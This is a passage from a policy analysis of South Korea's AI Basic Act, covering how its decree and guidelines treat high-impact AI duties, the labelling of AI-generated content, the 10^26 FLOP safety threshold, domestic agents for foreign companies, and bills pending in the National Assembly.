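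The Federation of Korean Industries now wants to change both of these rules. It told the ministry that operators can disclose little of what they have to publish because much of it is core technical information. It also said that deployers struggle to get the information they need from developers. It proposed abolishing the publication duty and requiring developers to give deployers their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection. On the second point, the federation has moved close to the Human Rights Commission's demand for binding cooperation. Requiring developers to share these plans would help deployers, but abolishing the publication duty would take away a public source of information for applicants about the systems that assess them.

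The federation also asked the ministry to treat in-house AI differently from commercial services, but only when the in-house AI isn't high-impact. It therefore didn't ask for an exemption for cases like Kang's bank.

In March 2026 the ministry published a draft of the notice meant to spell out the Article 34 duties for comment, but it had not issued the final version by late October. Its revision of the guidelines is meant to clarify operators' duties to manage risks and protect users, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). If "users" keeps its present meaning, clearer guidelines would still do little to protect the rejected applicant.

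### Proposals since the Act took effect

Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 in September 2026 that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant" effect is. Because the answer determines whether the duties apply, Sun wants the criteria in the Act or a binding regulation such as the decree, rather than in a ministerial notice.

This would make the rules more predictable for businesses and harder for the ministry to narrow through guidelines, as the surveillance example suggests it did. But it would also make them slower to update, because the ministry can revise a guideline when a new kind of product appears, while an amendment to the Act needs a vote. Putting the main criteria in the decree and the worked examples in the guideline would be a reasonable compromise.

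Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said at the same seminar as Kang that the Act doesn't adequately address compensation for victims, and suggested connecting it with existing liability law and insurance. Jung also wanted lawmakers to study the costs and benefits of any new regulation before passing it. In September, an association of administrative law scholars discussed public bodies' use of AI. ETNews's *"공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야"* (2026) reports calls during that discussion for decisions that officials can explain and citizens can contest.

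Two bills would put parts of this into law. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and other lawmakers proposed adding AI that significantly affects job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management to the high-impact list, as 안 reported. Their bill would settle some of the doubts about AI at work, but an employer that merely uses such a system would still count as a user unless the ministry changed its reading. The other bill, from Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and colleagues, would let people demand an explanation or review of AI judgments in public services, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026). Because it covers only public services, it would probably not help someone turned down by a private company.

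Chang prefers separate laws for fields such as health care and employment, because the science ministry's main job is to promote industry and other ministries can't supervise AI without their own laws. The government may be moving partly in this direction. In November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said it would set a common direction for ministries to follow when they write or amend laws, with the AI Basic Act at the centre. ETNews's *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026) reports that the aim is consistency. Any benefit to job applicants and patients depends on whether the common direction allows employment and health laws to give employers and hospitals duties that the AI Basic Act does not.

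## Labelling, the computing threshold and duties on foreign companies

The labelling rules apply to many businesses that the high-impact rules don't cover. A company that doesn't use AI to assess patients or job applicants still has to label output if it offers customers a chatbot or an image generator. The ministry changed the permitted labelling methods between its two drafts of the decree.

### From the September draft to the final rule

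The September 2025 draft of Article 22(2) let operators label generative output in a form that either people or machines could read. The November draft kept both options but required operators that chose a machine-readable label to also tell people at least once, for example in text or speech, that generative AI had made the output. BSA printed the two versions side by side in its December letter.

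Suppose a company's image generator writes "made with AI" into each file's metadata, which software can read but viewers can't see. A user asks for a cartoon cat and downloads it. Under the September draft, the metadata was enough. The November draft also required the company to give a notice, perhaps a line of text on the download screen, but didn't require a visible label on the image itself.

The final decree keeps the November condition, now in Article 23(2). Jung Jooyeon quotes the text in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026), a Startup Alliance paper that gives Jung's views, not the organisation's.

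According to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, the ministry's guidelines require only an on-screen notice or logo for output that stays inside a service, such as a chatbot's replies. Output that users download or share needs either a watermark that people can see or hear, or a notice combined with metadata. Deepfakes, such as a realistic photograph of a politician taking a bribe, always need a label that people can recognise, so metadata is not enough. The draft decree was looser, because it allowed realistic fakes to carry labels that users could check with software.

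BSA asked the ministry to restore the September wording. Its October letter had welcomed the draft guidelines because they accepted invisible marks, including those that follow C2PA, an international standard for recording where a file came from. In December, BSA argued that the extra notice duplicated the metadata and contradicted those guidelines. It also said it was unclear what "at least once" meant for a long conversation or continuous video, and warned that users would learn to ignore frequent notices.

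The final guidelines follow the decree, which removes the contradiction, but not in the way BSA wanted. The complaint about duplication has some merit for the cat picture. Anyone who reads the notice on the download screen has just asked an AI for the picture and already knows that AI made it, while people who come across the picture later never see the notice. But metadata alone wouldn't help most of them either, because few people inspect a file before believing it, and screenshots don't keep the metadata.

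### Edits and conversions

BSA also wanted an exception for minor edits that don't change the content's meaning, such as adjusting brightness, cropping or removing noise. Its examples were a photographer who uses AI to blur a licence plate and a journalist who uses it to caption a press conference. The EU exempts AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material.

Article 23(4) of the Korean decree exempts services that obviously run on AI and internal business use, and lets the minister add other exemptions by notice. Jung reports that businesses can't find worked examples of how these exemptions apply. Businesses may therefore label more than they have to.

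Jung would also treat converting existing information into another form differently from generating new content. Conversion includes turning speech into text, translating a document and reading a book aloud to a blind person, while synthesising a real person's voice to make them say something they never said is generation. The distinction is sensible, but the same speech software can do both, so an exception would have to depend on the use, not the type of software.

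The Federation of Korean Industries has a related worry about the Act's definition of generative AI, which covers systems that produce output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. According to Busan Ilbo, the federation told the ministry in October 2026 that the definition could cover software that only produces a score or a probability. It wants the definition limited to AI meant for making content such as text, pictures and video.

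### Who attaches the label

CCIA wanted the decree to put the transparency duties on deployers alone. It argued that developers, especially those abroad, often can't tell how a customer has adapted their model or what the customer's users see. It also asked the ministry to accept notices that comply with equivalent foreign rules.

The guidelines largely meet the first request. They place the duty on the business, Korean or foreign, that offers the AI product or service directly to users. OpenAI must therefore label what ChatGPT produces for Korean users, but a Korean startup that builds its own service on OpenAI's model must label that service's output. BSA had called this division an important step forward when it appeared in the draft guidelines. CCIA wanted it in the decree, which is binding.

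BSA also wanted the duty to label realistic fakes to apply only when somebody makes the content public, and to fall on whoever posts or distributes it. It argued that the company behind an image generator can't know the context in which a picture will appear or whether viewers will think it's real.

That is true, but the person who posts the picture is usually a user, who has no duties under the Act. Even a film studio that uses AI-made effects counts as a user, as Lee Geun-woo notes in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026). The ministry couldn't have adopted BSA's proposal through the decree, because it would have moved the duty to people the Act doesn't regulate.

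Jung says the labelling rules leave a gap when a startup supplies the AI behind a city government's service for residents. The two may disagree about which of them must label the output, and they have to settle it in their contract. To decide who is responsible, Jung would start with whoever deals with the final user, while also considering the model developer's influence.

### Naver, Kakao and other platforms

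Naver and Kakao also run platforms where users share AI-made content. In September 2024 the Korea Communications Commission was pursuing a separate labelling rule for large platforms through the law on information and communications networks. Asia Business Daily's *Nakao AI Content to Get 'Tags'* reported that users would have to confirm whether pictures and videos they uploaded to Naver blogs or KakaoTalk chats were AI-made. The newspaper reported that the industry had asked for more time to prepare, but did not attribute the request to either company.

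Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a Seoul seminar that the AI Basic Act didn't clearly require social networks and streaming services to keep labels on AI-generated content. Park favoured a separate law to deal with this, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026). A company like Naver must label the output of any generative service it offers, but has no clear duty to preserve the label on an image a user uploads to a blog.

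### The case for a label people can see

The science ministry said in August 2024, four months before the Act passed, that it would include a watermark requirement to counter deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. When it released the final guidelines, the ministry called watermarks "a minimum safety measure" and part of a global trend. Jung says businesses broadly accept the aim.

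ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, rejects mandatory labels altogether. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), it argues that people who want to deceive can remove labels, and that Korean users will still see unlabelled content on foreign platforms and may wrongly trust it. It recommends promoting voluntary standards such as C2PA, teaching people to judge sources, and passing specific laws against harms such as harassment and election deception.

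A label can help when nobody set out to deceive, as when someone makes a realistic clip as a joke and others forward it without the explanation. ITIF is right that it won't stop a determined forger. A visible mark survives a screenshot unless somebody crops it out. Laws against specific harms mostly apply after the damage is done, so they are a weak substitute for telling viewers beforehand.

BSA wants the rules to support C2PA, whereas Jung warns that requiring or even recommending one international standard could add costs for startups and favour large companies. For a small company, a simple visible mark may be the easiest way to comply. Jung would require strong labels for deepfakes and for false information about elections or finance, and relax or waive them for low-risk uses such as spelling correction and camera filters. The ministry's guidelines partly match this approach. They are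 strictest about deepfakes, but they still require a label on a downloaded AI-generated picture of a cat.

### How the computing threshold works

The decree sets the threshold for the safety duties in Article 32 at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. This figure is the total for the whole of training, not a measure of the computer's speed.

Passing the threshold isn't enough to bring a system under the rule. The ministry's draft safety notice adds two conditions, which BSA quotes:

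- the system uses the most advanced AI technology currently in use
- it risks a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety and basic rights.

The ministry published the safety notice for comment in July 2026 and had not adopted it by late October, according to Busan Ilbo. Companies have therefore been under the safety duty since January without final rules on how to meet it. Outsiders also can't readily tell which models qualify, because leading developers often don't publish how much computation they used.

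CCIA called the safety duties "not onerous" and in line with what companies already do voluntarily. BSA objected to the reporting requirement in the draft guidelines, which asked operators to send results to the ministry every year and within a month of discovering a new risk. It wanted companies to keep the results on file and hand them over only if the ministry was investigating actual harm. That would reduce paperwork and the risk of leaks, but the ministry would learn of a danger only after it had caused harm.

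Both groups wanted the threshold to apply to models, not systems, so that companies wouldn't have to reassess the same underlying risks for every product built on one model.

### Whether computation measures risk

CCIA, BSA and ITIF all argued that computation is a poor guide to danger. CCIA's example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered as capable as models above the line. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a piece of text). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

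6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so CCIA was right that the rule would not cover the model. The 10^25 threshold that the National Human Rights Commission and the civil society coalition wanted would not cover it either. Both bodies accepted computation as the measure and disagreed only about the level.

BSA complained that the threshold treats every computation-heavy model as dangerous. The notice's extra conditions would address this by exempting large models that pose no broad and serious risk. But they wouldn't bring an efficient model below the threshold under the rule, however dangerous it was.

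ITIF adds that small adjustments after training can make a model much more powerful at little cost. This counts against CCIA's proposal to exempt every fine-tuned version of a covered model. CCIA's request for regular reviews of the threshold is easier to support, because training methods keep getting more efficient.

Computation has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. ITIF would instead have the national AI safety institute evaluate systems after release, when they have real users. These evaluations would catch problems that a threshold misses, but they would come too late to be the only check on the most capable models. The ministry could use the threshold to decide which models to examine first and add others based on test results.

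Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that could allow something similar. It would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, 안 reports.

### The claim of discrimination against US companies

CCIA also argued that the threshold would apply mainly to US developers and leave out their Korean and Chinese competitors. It said this could conflict with South Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under KORUS, its free trade agreement with the United States.

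The threshold applies to Korean and foreign companies on the same conditions. CCIA's argument isn't hopeless, because a neutral rule can still discriminate in practice. But it would need evidence that the rule burdens US companies while sparing competitors with comparable products, and CCIA gave only one example, a Chinese model. It didn't say which trade provisions it had in mind or list the models above and below the threshold. The safety of very powerful AI also gives the ministry an obvious reason for the rule other than protecting domestic companies.

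The US government's advice to exporters is less critical. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, describes the rules as flexible and less prescriptive than the EU's, and does not complain of discrimination. It advises American companies to prepare Korean-language notices, labels and records before they enter the market, and says South Korea "remains attractive". Because the guidance is meant to help companies sell abroad, it is a poor guide to what US trade negotiators might argue.

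### Which foreign companies need an agent

The duty to appoint a domestic agent does single out foreign companies. A company without an office in South Korea needs one if it meets any of these criteria, which the International Trade Administration lists:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
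- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year
- a past fine for disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation.

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the same three size thresholds. The fourth criterion will rarely matter while the ministry is holding off on fines.

BSA objected to counting global revenue and wanted the ministry to count only revenue from Korean users. Under the global test, a foreign software company with worldwide sales of 2 trillion won would need an agent even if it had only a few hundred Korean customers. BSA's proposal would be fairer to such a company, and the separate test for daily users would still cover a popular free service. But the ministry would have to check how a multinational divides its revenue between countries, which is harder than reading the total in its accounts.

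BSA also asked the ministry to make clear that the agent is only a contact point and isn't liable for what the company does, because it worried that qualified firms would otherwise refuse the work. Article 36 of the Act already treats an agent's violation as the company's own.

ITIF wants to drop the size thresholds and tie oversight to whether a system is high-impact, wherever its provider is located. It argues that stricter rules for foreign companies alone create loopholes for domestic ones. But domestic companies have the same labelling and safety duties, and the ministry can already reach them at their offices. A foreign chatbot with millions of Korean users might not be high-impact, but its provider still has to label its output, and the ministry needs somebody to contact if the provider doesn't.

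### Enquiries to the ministry and bills in the National Assembly

Labelling seems to be the more common difficulty, since transparency accounted for 212 of the 461 enquiries to the ministry's support desk, nearly twice as many as high-impact AI. But many more companies offer generative AI than use AI to assess patients or job applicants, so the difference doesn't prove that the labelling rules are less clear. 조 also reports complaints that invisible watermarks are practically unusable because companies have to add a notice anyway, as BSA had predicted.

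The International Trade Administration says the ministry is generally deferring investigations as well as fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties still apply, but for ordinary labelling failures the grace period has been more lenient than BSA expected and much closer to the suspension it wanted.

Two bills from July 2026 would change the labelling rules. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 colleagues introduced the first on 8 July. It would waive the label when AI only assists with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the material or meaning the user supplied. Kim argued that a uniform rule doesn't reflect how people create things and shouldn't stifle legitimate work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation*. The title of Digital Policy Alert's entry on the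 labelling exemptions indicates that the bill also covers cultural products.

This would give BSA nearly the exception it asked for, but the "or" could make it too broad. Kim's examples of simple editing include generating a background. If someone uses AI to put a politician in front of a burning building, a company could call the edit standard even though it changes the meaning of the picture. Requiring both conditions would exclude that edit from the exception but still cover the blurred licence plate.

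Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party sponsored the second bill, which 안 dates to 26 July and Digital Policy Alert to 27 July. It would require developers to attach machine-readable marks, and companies that build services on their models to provide labels that users can recognise. In the cat example, the company that made the image model would write the metadata and the company running the app would show the notice.

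Each company would then do the part it can do best, and a startup wouldn't have to build invisible watermarking itself. A legal expert quoted by 조 similarly said it would be more efficient to give the duty to model developers, who have the technical means. CCIA had asked for the opposite. Foreign developers whose models are used in Korean services would take on a duty from which the guidelines currently exempt them.

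Digital Policy Alert lists both bills as under deliberation, and Lee Geun-woo says Ahn's was still pending in mid-November. The ministry's own proposals mainly concern who should carry the Act's duties, and it planned to discuss them at a public hearing in December.
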